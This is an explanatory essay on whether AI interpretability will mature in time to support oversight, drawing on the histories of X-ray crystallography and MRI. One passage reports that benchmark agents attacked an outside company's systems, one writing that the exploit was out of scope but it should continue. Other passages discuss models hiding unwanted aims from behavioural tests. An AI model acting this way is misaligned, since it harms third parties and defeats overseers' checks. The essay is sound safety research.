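# Will AI interpretability mature in time to support the oversight of advanced AI?

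## What would have to mature, and how past methods can inform a forecast

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that explains or predicts a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation, whereas ordinary testing examines its inputs and outputs. Some researchers and companies want to use it for oversight, in which people, or tools they trust, check what an AI model does and why, and can correct or stop it. In particular, they want it to inform safety decisions, meaning choices to train, release, restrict or withdraw a model based on evidence about its risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by September 2026 every leading AI company had a team trying to work out what its own models were doing. The methods are still young and the models are improving quickly, so whether interpretability will be dependable by the time oversight needs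 it depends partly on how soon the methods mature. The history of earlier scientific methods offers some evidence on how long that might take.

### Why a trained model is opaque

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, is a long calculation. In a language model, text enters as lists of numbers. Successive layers multiply these by other numbers, called weights, add up the products and pass on the results, until the last layer gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. A large model has billions of weights. During training, a computer compares the model's output with the desired output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, and repeats this an enormous number of times. People write this procedure and pick the data, but they don't choose the weights themselves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding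 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

A company can record every number its model computes while processing an input, but the model remains opaque because the company cannot translate those numbers into concepts people understand. The numbers are called activations and, unlike the model's weights, they differ for each input. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes early attempts to interpret them. In models that classify images, researchers found single units, or neurons, that responded to cars, and showed that these drew on other neurons that responded to wheels. In language models, most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over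 many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept, often using a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

Features become more informative once researchers can see how one leads to another. If a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with a feature for "capital" to produce Austin. A model that had simply memorised the answer would also say Austin, so researchers could not tell the two cases apart from the output alone. Researchers can also change a feature's strength and see what happens. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model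 began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model says. A simpler tool is the probe, a classifier trained to read one property from activations, such as the length of a sentence. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues warn researchers against concluding too much from presence alone.

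### What watching behaviour leaves out

The usual way to check a model is to give it tasks and see what it does. These tests cover only a sample of the situations the model will meet, and they are weakest at detecting deception. Amodei compares them to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but can't be relied on. He wants interpretability to work like an exam the student hasn't seen in advance. Training may reward a model for appearing to have the right aims. Evidence from inside the model remains an independent check only as long as nobody trains the model to make that evidence look reassuring.

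The chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts, lies between outward behaviour and internal computation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. According to Axios, one agent had written that the exploit was outside the intended scope and that it should continue, so investigators could read this directly, without interpretability tools. This kind of oversight works as long as the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the action. Google DeepMind hopes its interpretability tools will expose mismatches between the two.

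Some researchers in the field doubt that safety decisions should be based on these tools yet. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), himself an interpretability researcher, asked what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. For the near term, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing. He gave the example of the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which people noticed in the model's behaviour. The company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions, with no publicly known contribution from interpretability. But Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rose and the situations became more adversarial.

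A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that checking models for unwanted aims was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability, but the difficulty he describes is roughly the breakdown that Potts had predicted. It is evidence that new techniques are needed, but it doesn't show whether interpretability can provide them.

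### The dates in Amodei's race

Amodei described interpretability as being in a race with model intelligence. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he called an "MRI for AI". Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

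On these dates, the scanner could arrive years after the powerful AI systems. Five to ten years from April 2025 is April 2030 to April 2035. If the systems arrived at the end of 2027 and the scanner in April 2030, people would have to oversee them without it for more than two years. If the systems arrived in the middle of 2026 and the scanner in April 2035, the gap would be nearly nine years. Neither gap is quite a prediction, since "within" allows the scanner to come sooner and "as soon as" allows the AI to come later. But the early date for AI no longer looks remote. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could qualify as artificial general intelligence.

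The 2027 goal does not close the gap either. Anthropic could meet it in December 2027, a year or more after the systems it was meant for arrive, and a goal is weaker than a bet. Amodei himself worried that there might not be enough time. He argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they might use to get interpretability right. He added that the race is not all-or-nothing, because every advance makes it easier to diagnose some problems. This seems correct, but how much a partial advance helps depends on what people want to use it for.

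### Four steps of maturity

It is hard to put a date on "reliably" or "most", so the table replaces them with four steps that one can look for in the history of any method. The scale was made for this comparison and has no official standing in any of these fields.

| Step | What has happened | What fixes the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First demonstration | Someone has shown that the method works at least once | Publication of the result |
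| 2. Routine replication | Groups independent of the inventors get results of the same kind as a matter of course | The time when such results become ordinary |
| 3. Measured error rates and shared standards | Researchers know how often the method misses and how often it gives a false alarm, and agree on how to report this | The first large test against known answers, or the first agreed standard |
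| 4. Acceptance | People responsible for a consequential decision treat the method's result as grounds for it | The first rule, ruling or regular practice that depends on it |

Step 4 sometimes comes before step 3. A court, a hospital or a company can begin to act on a method's results before anyone has counted how often those results are wrong. The year of acceptance then shows only when people came to trust the method, whether or not they were right to.

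The third step is the hard one for interpretability. Measuring an error rate requires ground truth, an independently known correct answer to check the method against, and nobody has an independent list of the aims that training has given a commercial model. Researchers can get around this by creating a known answer themselves. In an auditing game, one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and other teams look for it. Amodei mentions an Anthropic auditing game in which several teams found the flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools.

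The field's shared standards are also still evolving, according to Barez and colleagues, who propose a common framework for evaluating its claims. Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If she is right, interpretability cannot complete step 3 for this purpose on its own, because there is no agreed quantity yet for it to measure.

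### Finding a problem and ruling one out

In finding use, a method turns up a problem and something else confirms it. For example, a plumber gets a high moisture reading on a wall, opens the plaster there and sees the leak. In assurance use, a person treats a method's clean result as evidence that a problem is absent, as when someone runs a cable detector over a wall, hears no alert and drills.

A hypothetical example shows how much the demands of finding flaws and providing assurance differ. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a certain dangerous flaw, and that a method flags 70% of the flawed models and 5% of the sound ones. It will produce 70 true alarms and 45 false ones. This is a great help in finding flaws, since investigators can examine 115 models closely instead of 1,000 and will confirm the flaw in 70 of them. The method is poor for assurance, because 30 of the 885 models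 it doesn't flag have the flaw, so a clean result lowers the risk only from 10% to about 3.4%. If the method missed 1% of flawed models instead of 30%, the remaining risk would be about one in 850.

The value of a clean result therefore depends heavily on the miss rate, which researchers learn at step 3. Finding use can begin much earlier, perhaps even at step 1, if researchers have good ways to confirm what they find. Amodei's comparison with medicine covers both uses. He imagines a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to check on the treatment. The doctor uses the first scan to look for something to treat, which is finding use. If the second scan is clean and the doctor sends the patient home, that is assurance use, as it would be if a company released a model because its scan was clean.

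### Forecasting from a reference class

Amodei based his bet on recent progress in the field, especially the tracing of computations like the one from Dallas to Austin. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky would have called this an internal approach (*Intuitive Prediction*, 1977), because it works from the particulars of the case. They contrasted it with an external approach, in which the forecaster asks how long similar projects usually last. The similar past cases are the reference class, and how often or how fast something happened among them is the base rate.

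The internal approach tends to give dates that are too early, an error Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy. A building is finished on time only if nothing delays it, such as a late delivery, a strike or unusual weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but if there are ten possible mishaps, each with an independent 7% chance of happening, at least one is more likely than not to happen.

The best-known illustration is a project of Kahneman's own, which he describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. He had assembled a team to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making, and after about a year he asked its members how long the textbook would take. Their answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how long comparable teams had taken. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had known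 this when he gave an estimate in line with everyone else's. The book took another eight years. Kahneman calls the closeness of the match a fluke, and defends the method on the more general ground that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

Kahneman and Tversky did not propose to throw away what experts know about the particular case. In their procedure one chooses a reference class, estimates the spread of outcomes in it, asks the expert for an intuitive estimate, judges how well such estimates usually predict, and then moves the estimate towards the class average:

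corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if the expert's information is useless and 1 if it predicts perfectly. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, the average for such books is 4,000, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected estimate is the average plus 0.6 times the difference of 8,000, or 8,800 copies. ρ also limits how precise a forecast can be. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range of uncertainty for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times the range for its class, so when ρ is 0.4 the range is still 92% as wide as the range for the class. For interpretability, Amodei's 5 to 10 years can serve as the intuitive estimate, but nobody has a long record of such predictions from which to calculate ρ.

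Kahneman and Tversky included the date of an effective cure for leukaemia among their examples of "essentially unique" problems, which have little or no base rate to go on. Forecasting when a scientific method will mature poses a similar difficulty. They suggested a partial remedy, which is to forecast a different quantity. For example, development projects in different technologies may be hard to compare by cost but easy to compare by the percentage by which they overran. Similarly, a forecast for interpretability could replace the question of when it will be ready, which has no precedents, with the question of how many years pass between a method's first demonstration and its accepted use, which has several.

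### Which cases, and which years

The answer will depend on which past cases the forecaster chooses. The philosopher Alan Hájek describes the general difficulty in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. The same event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Hájek argues that versions of this problem affect the main accounts of probability, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief, and not only the frequency account, with which it is usually associated. A forecaster therefore can't avoid it by setting the history aside and relying on judgment.

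X-ray crystallography, magnetic resonance imaging and genomics are natural comparisons for interpretability because each made some hidden structure readable. But they are famous because they succeeded, so the sample should also include methods that failed. If Fox had counted only finished textbooks, his base rate would have left out the 40% of teams that gave up.

Interpretability may also differ from all of these methods in ways that affect how quickly it matures. Potts points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that they ought to be easier to understand than living things. But AI companies replace their models every few months, while a protein stays the same as crystallographers improve their technique. Because the historical cases are so few and so different, they can support a range of years but hardly a precise average.

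The choice of starting event can matter just as much. Barez and colleagues' history of interpretability offers at least four. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks could learn units with recognisable meanings. In 2014 researchers made pictures of what an image-classifying network had learned. Work on networks as collections of understandable mechanisms appeared in 2020, and by the middle of 2024 researchers could extract features from language models with billions of weights. Suppose, for illustration, that comparable methods took 30 years from first demonstration to acceptance. The forecast would then be 2016, already ten years past, if we count from 1986, and 2054 if we count from 2024. The end point is just as open to choice, because someone may base a decision on a method long before such decisions are routine.

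Every case therefore needs the year of each step, the application those years refer to, and the number of years between steps. The application has to be specific, because one method can be at step 4 for one purpose and at step 1 for another. Magnetic resonance imaging, for example, could show anatomy long before it could be used to read mental activity, so there is no single answer to how long it took to mature. If a method has not yet reached a step, counting the years to the present gives only a minimum.

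## X-ray crystallography: from the first diffraction pattern to routine protein structures

X-ray crystallography locates the atoms in a crystal from how the crystal scatters X-rays. It is a favourable precedent for interpretability, because atoms have definite positions and physicists understood the scattering within two years of first seeing it. Even so, more than eighty years passed between the first scattering pattern and the first HIV drugs that chemists designed with the method's help. Crystallographers also had to go through the early stages twice, first for simple crystals such as table salt and then, far more slowly, for proteins, the large folded molecules that carry out most of the functions of living cells.

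### What the detector records

A crystal is one small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in three directions. The wavelength of X-rays is close to the distance between neighbouring atoms, which is a few ångströms (an ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). When a beam of X-rays enters the crystal, the electrons in every atom scatter a little of it in all directions. The scattered waves cancel out in most directions, but in a few they arrive in step and reinforce one another, and a film or detector there records a spot.

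The physicist Lawrence Bragg found an easy way to calculate these directions. He treated the crystal as a stack of parallel planes of atoms, each of which reflects a little of the beam. Reflections from neighbouring planes reinforce one another when

nλ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d the distance between planes, θ the angle between the beam and the planes, and n any whole number. For planes 2.8 Å apart, which is the distance between neighbouring atoms in table salt, X-rays with a wavelength of 1.5 Å give their first reflection at about 15.5 degrees. The positions of the spots therefore show the size and shape of the unit cell, while their brightness depends on the arrangement of the atoms inside it.

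Working back from brightness to atoms is harder. Each spot comes from a wave, which has an amplitude (its height) and a phase (the position of its crests). A crystallographer who knew both for every spot could add up the waves and get a map of the electrons, with a peak at each atom. Along one direction, and leaving out constants, the sum is

ρ(x) = Σ |F_h| cos(2πhx − φ_h)

where ρ(x) is the density of electrons at position x in the cell, |F_h| is the amplitude of wave number h, and φ_h is its phase. A detector measures only intensity, which is proportional to the square of the amplitude. The crystallographer can calculate |F_h| from it but learns nothing about φ_h, and this is the phase problem.

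Two waves are enough to show how much the phases matter. If both have an amplitude of 1 and a phase of 0, their sum has one tall peak, at x = 0. Changing the second phase to 180 degrees replaces it with two lower peaks, at about x = 0.21 and x = 0.79. The detector would record the same two intensities in both cases, so the crystallographer could not tell one atom from two.

### Salt and diamond

Walter Friedrich, Paul Knipping and Max Laue obtained the first X-ray diffraction pattern in Munich in the spring of 1912. Michael Eckert (2012) recounts in *Max von Laue and the discovery of X-ray diffraction in 1912* that they began experimenting on 21 April. The head of their institute deposited a one-page report with the Bavarian Academy of Science on 4 May.

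The discoverers misunderstood the pattern. According to Eckert's longer history, *Disputed discovery* (2012), Laue expected the beam to make the crystal's atoms emit X-rays of their own, which would form the pattern. Friedrich later recalled that they had first placed the photographic plates away from the main beam, where little showed up. Henry Moseley, a physicist in Manchester, wrote to his mother that autumn that they had "entirely failed to understand what it meant". Lawrence Bragg's father, William, mistakenly thought that X-rays were particles travelling down alleys between the atoms. Lawrence presented the correct explanation in Cambridge on 11 November 1912, then tested it by tilting a sheet of mica in the beam and checking that the spot moved as a reflection should. By early 1914 Paul Ewald and others had shown that his account agreed with a corrected version of Laue's.

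The first crystal structures came in 1913. In June Lawrence Bragg read a paper to the Royal Society on table salt and similar crystals, and that summer he and his father worked out the structure of diamond. *Golden oldies* (Massera and Helliwell, 2023) quotes Lawrence's later admission that he had relied on "rather indirect and slender evidence" for the salts. His father's new instrument, which measured reflections one at a time, soon gave much stronger evidence for the same structure.

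For crystals this simple, researchers could get round the phase problem by guessing an arrangement of atoms, calculating the pattern it would produce and comparing this with the observed one. *A history of experimental phasing in macromolecular crystallography* (Isaacs, 2016) reports that this remained the normal procedure for decades. The method soon spread beyond its inventors. In 1925 Robert Havighurst, a graduate student at Harvard, calculated the density of electrons in salt, and in 1929 Kathleen Lonsdale used a related compound to show that the benzene ring is flat. The 1920s are therefore a reasonable date for routine replication, about a decade after the first demonstration.

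### Mercury in haemoglobin

A protein can contain thousands of atoms, far too many for researchers to guess their arrangement. Nobody obtained a diffraction pattern from a protein crystal until 1934, when John Desmond Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot (later Hodgkin) found that the crystals had to stay wet. Max Perutz began work on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in 1937. Solving its structure took him 22 years, according to *Protein crystallography and drug discovery*, a history of exchanges between universities and drug companies. *Wandering about allostery* says that everybody considered the task impossible and that progress was marginal for a long time.

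Perutz's way round the phase problem was to attach mercury to the protein. A mercury atom has 80 electrons, against six for carbon, so it changes the brightness of the spots measurably. The method works only if the mercury leaves the rest of the crystal as it was, and for this reason its name is isomorphous ("same shape") replacement. It has three stages:

1. The crystallographer measures the amplitudes twice, once for the plain protein (|F_P|) and once for the protein with the heavy atom (|F_PH|).
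2. From the differences, the crystallographer locates the heavy atoms. Arthur Patterson had shown in 1934 that a map made from squared amplitudes, which requires no phases, displays the distances between atoms. A few mercury atoms are a small enough puzzle to solve in this way. Their positions give the amplitude and phase of the heavy atoms' own wave, |F_H| and φ_H.
3. The two waves must add up to the third, which leaves the protein's phase, φ_P, as the only unknown in

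|F_PH|² = |F_P|² + |F_H|² + 2 |F_P| |F_H| cos(φ_P − φ_H)

If |F_P| is 100, |F_H| is 20 and |F_PH| is 110, the cosine is 0.425, and φ_P is 65 degrees above or below φ_H. Determining which takes a second heavy atom in a different place. For some spots the crystal's symmetry allows only two phases, 0 and 180 degrees, so one heavy atom is enough. Perutz's group published phases for these spots in 1954. Isaacs writes that by 1959 other crystallographers had described how to combine two heavy atoms and how to give less weight to the phases most likely to be wrong.

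Sources differ on the date of the first protein structures because they count different events. *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* dates John Kendrew's structure of myoglobin, a smaller relative of haemoglobin, to 1957 and Perutz's structure of haemoglobin to 1959. Kendrew's group published a blurred model of myoglobin in 1958. A detailed myoglobin structure and the first haemoglobin structure appeared together in *Nature* on 13 February 1960. By publication date, the method was first demonstrated on proteins in 1958. *Happy 100th, structural biology* notes that Kendrew and Perutz had expected orderly helices. They found complicated folds instead, which is some evidence that they were not just reading their expectations into the data.

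Protein crystallography took longer to become routine. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive where crystallographers deposit their structures, opened in 1971 with only seven. Isaacs describes techniques that later made the work much easier, including X-ray sources with adjustable wavelengths in the late 1970s and, in 1990, a general way of building selenium into proteins to serve as the heavy atom. By then laboratories around the world were routinely solving protein structures.

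### A good fit to a wrong model

With a map in hand, the crystallographer builds a model of the protein into it, and a program adjusts the atoms to improve the fit, a stage called refinement. The traditional measure of fit is the R factor:

R = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

Here |F_obs| is the measured amplitude of a spot and |F_calc| is the amplitude calculated from the model. If three spots have measured amplitudes of 100, 60 and 40 and the model gives 90, 66 and 44, the differences add up to 20 and R is 20/200, or 10%. Atoms placed at random in a protein crystal would give an R of about 59%. According to *Model versus experimental data* (Kleywegt, 2006), crystallographers for years took an R below 25% as a sign that a model was essentially right.

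A program can lower R without making the model more accurate. Each atom has at least three adjustable parameters, its coordinates, and a low-resolution data set may contain too few measurements to determine them all. The crystallographer can also lower R by adding parameters, discarding measurements that disagree with the model, or loosening the rules that keep bonds at realistic lengths. *Validation of protein crystal structures* (2006) describes a test in which Kleywegt and a colleague deliberately ran a protein's chain backwards through the map. By the usual measures of the time, this model looked better than a carefully refined correct one. Interpretability researchers have likewise found that a flexible enough method can fit an explanation to almost anything, even a network with random weights.

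Axel Brünger proposed a remedy in *Free R value* (1992). Before refinement, the crystallographer sets aside a small part of the data, typically about 2,000 spots, which the program never uses to adjust the model. Free R is R calculated on these spots alone. If refinement has improved the model, it should predict these spots better too, but if the program has only fitted noise, R will fall while free R stays high. Brünger later suggested caution about any model with a free R above 40%. Crystallographers also look at the gap between R and free R, and *Standards for MicroED*, a guide to a related technique, advises examining the model critically when the gap is well over five percentage points.

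Kleywegt considers free R much more reliable than R and harder to manipulate, though he lists it among the innovations that most crystallographers were slow to adopt. Free R is the best candidate for the start of step 3 in proteins, but it is calculated for one model at a time and doesn't show how many published structures are wrong.

### Drugs against HIV

HIV needs an enzyme, its protease, to cut long chains of viral protein into working parts. Crystallographers published the first structures of this enzyme in 1989. Chemists could then see the groove where the cutting happens and design molecules to block it. The United States approved the first three drugs of this kind, saquinavir, ritonavir and indinavir, between December 1995 and March 1996. Crystallography contributed more to some of these drugs than to others. The designers of saquinavir, for example, worked largely from the stretches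 of protein that the enzyme was known to cut.

Companies were making expensive decisions based partly on crystal structures, so this counts as step 4. But they were using the structures to find drugs, not to assure safety. A structure suggested which molecules were worth making, and laboratory tests and clinical trials then showed whether they worked and were safe. A wrong structure would have wasted the company's time and money, but patients would still have had the trials to protect them. Regulators did not have to accept a structure as proof of safety, whereas some people want interpretability to provide something closer to that proof. The 1995 date is therefore weak evidence about how long it takes for a method to be used for assurance.

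### Five papers with the wrong structure

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang and Christopher Roth of the Scripps Research Institute published a structure of MsbA, a protein that carries molecules across the membrane of a bacterial cell. Proteins of this type help bacteria and cancer cells resist drugs. Chang's group published four more papers by the end of 2005, on MsbA and on another transporter, EmrE. All five were wrong, and the group retracted three of them in December 2006 and the other two soon after. Other papers had cited the five papers 729 times, according to Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*.

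The cause was a small mistake in a program from Chang's own laboratory. Diffraction spots come in pairs, from opposite sides of the same planes, and the two spots in a pair are normally equally bright. Heavy atoms make them differ slightly, and crystallographers use the sign of this difference to work out phases and to tell a structure from its mirror image. The program swapped the two spots in each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference.

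Data with reversed signs can still produce a clear map. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, reversed the signs in the data for two proteins with known structures. The software then found heavy atoms in mirror-image positions, which matched the reversed data, and produced a mirror image of the correct map that was otherwise just as good. On one statistic that crystallographers use to monitor this stage, the correct data for the first protein scored 73.5% and the reversed data 73.6%.

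Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids, which normally coil into right-handed helices. In a mirrored map the helices turn the wrong way, which should reveal the error. Whether anyone can see this depends on the map's resolution, the size of its finest detail. Jeffrey found the direction of the helices clearly visible at 3.8 Å and very difficult to detect at 4.5 Å, the resolution of the 2001 study. Chang's group built normal helices into a mirrored map and connected them in the wrong order.

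Free R initially indicated a problem: for the 2001 model it was 45%, above Brünger's threshold. The group blamed disorder in the crystal and refined 16 overlapping copies of the model at once, which lowered free R from 45% to 38% and R from 38% to 27%. Jeffrey identifies two further problems across the five studies. The spots held back were chosen at random, but because the crystals contained several copies of the same molecule, those spots were partly predictable from the others and so weren't a fair test. In at least three of the studies, the group also left out the weakest measurements, which tends to make both R and free R look better. The table gives Jeffrey's figures for the four structures he could compare with a corrected version.

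| Structure | Wrong model, R / free R | Corrected model, R / free R |
|---|---|---|
| MsbA from *E. coli* | 27% / 38% | 28% / 31% |
| MsbA from *Salmonella* | 28% / 33% | 34% / 36% |
| EmrE with a bound molecule | 28% / 35% | 33% / 36% |
| EmrE alone | 32% / 35% | 34% / 36% |

In three of the four cases the wrong model had the better free R, though the comparison is rough because the data and their resolution were not always the same. The gap between R and free R is a better warning sign. It is wider for every wrong model, but for EmrE alone the difference, three points against two, is too small to have raised an alarm. Jeffrey concludes that the group paid more attention to getting free R into a publishable range than to checking the model against the map. Holding data back is a good test only if researchers don't treat the score as a target.

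Repetition did not help either. Each of the later papers had new measurements, but the group used the same program and interpreted the new maps in the light of the old structures, so five agreeing papers gave little more assurance than one. The evidence against the structures came from other researchers. *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE* (Korkhov and Tate, 2009) points out that a 2003 electron-microscope structure of EmrE was completely different from the crystal structures. Biochemical results also disagreed with the MsbA structure. Christopher Higgins, who studied this family of proteins in London, told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". The proof came in September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published the structure of a related transporter, which fitted the biochemical results.

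In the meantime, some researchers could not publish results that contradicted the structures, and Petsko (2007) wrote in *And the second shall be first* that he knew of at least one whose grant application was rejected for that reason. An error in one laboratory's software thus went uncorrected for five years, even though the field had held-out data, a public archive and four decades of experience with proteins. An AI company deciding whether to release a model would need to find such an error much sooner.

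### AlphaFold and the archive behind it

Biologists had long wanted to predict a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, without needing a crystal. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved this problem for single proteins in November 2020 at CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet made public. By July 2022, DeepMind had released more than 200 million predictions, roughly a thousand times the number of structures that experimenters had deposited in the Protein Data Bank in half a century. AlphaFold usually takes minutes or hours to predict a structure, while Perutz spent 22 years on one protein, so AI can speed up slow scientific work.

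But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from that same archive, together with large databases of protein sequences. Crystallographers had determined most of these structures and had spent decades learning to detect faulty ones. CASP provided an agreed way to score predictions and test structures that no entrant could have seen. When DeepMind first entered in 2018, the archive was 47 years old and the contest 24. DeepMind won decisively two years later, but a forecaster who counted only those two years would badly underestimate how long the work took.

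Interpretability has no comparable archive of networks paired with explanations known to be right. Researchers could perhaps build one much faster than crystallographers built theirs, because they can copy a network exactly and run thousands of experiments on it overnight. AI might help too, but it would first need some checked explanations to learn from.

Crystallographers still need to check their structures when they use AlphaFold. They often take a predicted structure as a first guess at the phases, so they don't have to add heavy atoms to the crystal. This brings back an old danger that Kleywegt calls model bias, in which mistakes in a starting model persist through refinement and become "self-fulfilling prophecies".

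### The dates, and the reasons for trust

| Step | Simple crystals | Proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First demonstration | 1912 (pattern), 1913 (structures) | 1934 (pattern), 1958 (structure) |
| 2. Routine replication | 1920s | Between 1971 and about 1990 |
| 3. Measured errors and shared standards | 1949 | From 1992 |
| 4. Acceptance | No single event | 1995–96 |

The 1949 entry is Durward Cruickshank's work on the precision of atomic positions in small molecules. Bragg's structure of salt came 45 years before the first protein structure, Kendrew's myoglobin. The first HIV drugs came 37 years after myoglobin and 61 years after the first protein diffraction pattern. Like the gap between simple crystals and proteins, interpretability has a gap between small networks built for research and large commercial models, and a method that works on the small networks may need much more development before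 it works on the large models.

Crystallographers eventually had good reasons to trust their results, and some of these reasons apply to interpretability better than others. They could use known physics to calculate exactly what pattern any proposed structure should produce, and interpretability researchers can likewise calculate exactly what a network does. But interpretability has no counterpart to the chemistry that fixes the length of a bond or the turn of a helix, so researchers can't reject an explanation just because it looks impossible. Crystallographers also tested structures against held-out data, and interpretability researchers can easily do the same by testing an explanation on inputs that weren't used to find it.

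Independent checks are harder to arrange because they require access. Massera and Helliwell attribute trust in crystal structures to the constant use of shared checking software and the Protein Data Bank's public validation reports. Kleywegt wanted every reader to have the model, the measurements and the map. Chang's group deposited some structures with only one atom for each amino acid, which made them much harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders checking an interpretability result on a commercial AI model usually have even less to work with, because the company doesn't release the weights.

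## Magnetic resonance imaging: quick to show anatomy, slow to read mental activity

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) became an approved medical tool eleven years after its first published image. Functional MRI (fMRI) uses the same scanners to infer which parts of the brain are active. After more than thirty years, surgeons rely on it for some decisions, but American courts have refused it as a lie detector. A likely reason for fMRI's slower progress is that doctors could check a picture of anatomy by surgery or autopsy, whereas researchers had no comparable way to check a claim about a mental state. Lack of effort doesn't explain it, since the number of papers mentioning fMRI rose from under 200 in 1995 to over 6,700 in 2015, according to Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump*.

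### A picture of two tubes of water

Much of the body is water, and the nucleus of each hydrogen atom in water behaves like a tiny magnet. In a strong magnetic field, slightly more of these nuclei point along the field than against it. A pulse of radio waves tips them sideways, and they then swing round the direction of the field and give off a radio signal with the frequency

f = γB

where B is the strength of the field in teslas and γ, for hydrogen, is about 42.6 megahertz per tesla. In a 1.5-tesla scanner the frequency is about 64 megahertz. Physicists had known of such signals since 1946. But in a uniform field all the water in a sample gives the same frequency, so the signal doesn't show where the water is.

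Paul Lauterbur, a chemist at Stony Brook in New York, made the field slightly stronger at one end of the sample, so that the frequency depended on position. If the field rises by 10 millitesla per metre, nuclei one centimetre apart differ in frequency by about 4,260 hertz, which a receiver can easily distinguish. Lauterbur repeated the measurement with the field sloping in different directions, combined the results, and in March 1973 published an image of two thin tubes of water. Pictures of the body also need contrast between tissues. Nuclei in fat, brain tissue and many tumours settle back into line with the field at different rates, and the timing of the radio pulses determines which tissues look bright.

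Researchers in Nottingham and New York imaged parts of living people in 1977, and a team in Aberdeen was scanning patients by 1980. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first commercial scanners in 1984, eleven years after Lauterbur's image. Counting from 1946 would give 38 years, but the earlier physics produced no images to check.

Once there were images, surgeons could see whether a tumour lay where the scan had shown it, and pathologists could slice a brain after death and compare the slices with the pictures. Doctors also learned from these checks how often the scans were wrong. In a trial at several American hospitals, published in 1990, Matthew Rifkin and colleagues checked scans of men with prostate cancer against the tissue that surgeons then removed. MRI correctly classified 77% of the advanced cancers but only 57% of the localised ones. Hospitals had been using approved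 scanners for six years by then, so for this purpose acceptance (step 4) came before measured error rates (step 3).

### Inferring activity from blood oxygen

When nerve cells in one part of the brain become more active, the blood vessels there widen and bring in more oxygen than the cells use. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen is weakly magnetic and disturbs the field around it, which weakens the radio signal. Fresh blood carries some of this haemoglobin away, so the signal rises, usually by a few per cent at most, and peaks about five seconds after the activity begins. Seiji Ogawa and colleagues at Bell Laboratories described the effect in rats in 1990. In 1992 three American groups used it to map brain activity in people who were watching lights or moving their hands.

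An fMRI study of a mental state therefore depends on the state involving particular nerve cells, those cells changing the flow of blood, and the blood changing the signal. Researchers could test the last two links. In 2001, Nikos Logothetis and colleagues recorded from electrodes in monkeys' brains during scans and found that the signal followed the electrical activity nearby. But no electrode can confirm that a volunteer was feeling envy, so researchers can rely only on the task they set and what the volunteer tells them.

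### Twenty thousand tests and a dead salmon

A scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, typically a few millimetres across. In a standard study, software tests each voxel separately to see whether its signal differs between two conditions, such as looking at faces and resting. The test gives a p value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the voxel doesn't respond at all. In early studies, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* explains, researchers commonly counted a voxel as active if p was below 0.001. This is fifty times stricter than the usual scientific threshold of 0.05, but it isn't strict enough for a whole brain. With 20,000 independent tests and no real activity anywhere,

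expected false positives = 20,000 × 0.001 = 20

and the chance of getting none at all is 0.999^20,000, or about two in a billion.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. A threshold of 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025, limits the chance of even one false positive in the whole brain to 5%. It also misses many real effects, so researchers often prefer less strict corrections. Signals in neighbouring voxels also rise and fall together, so false positives tend to form clumps, which look much more like an active brain region than scattered dots would.

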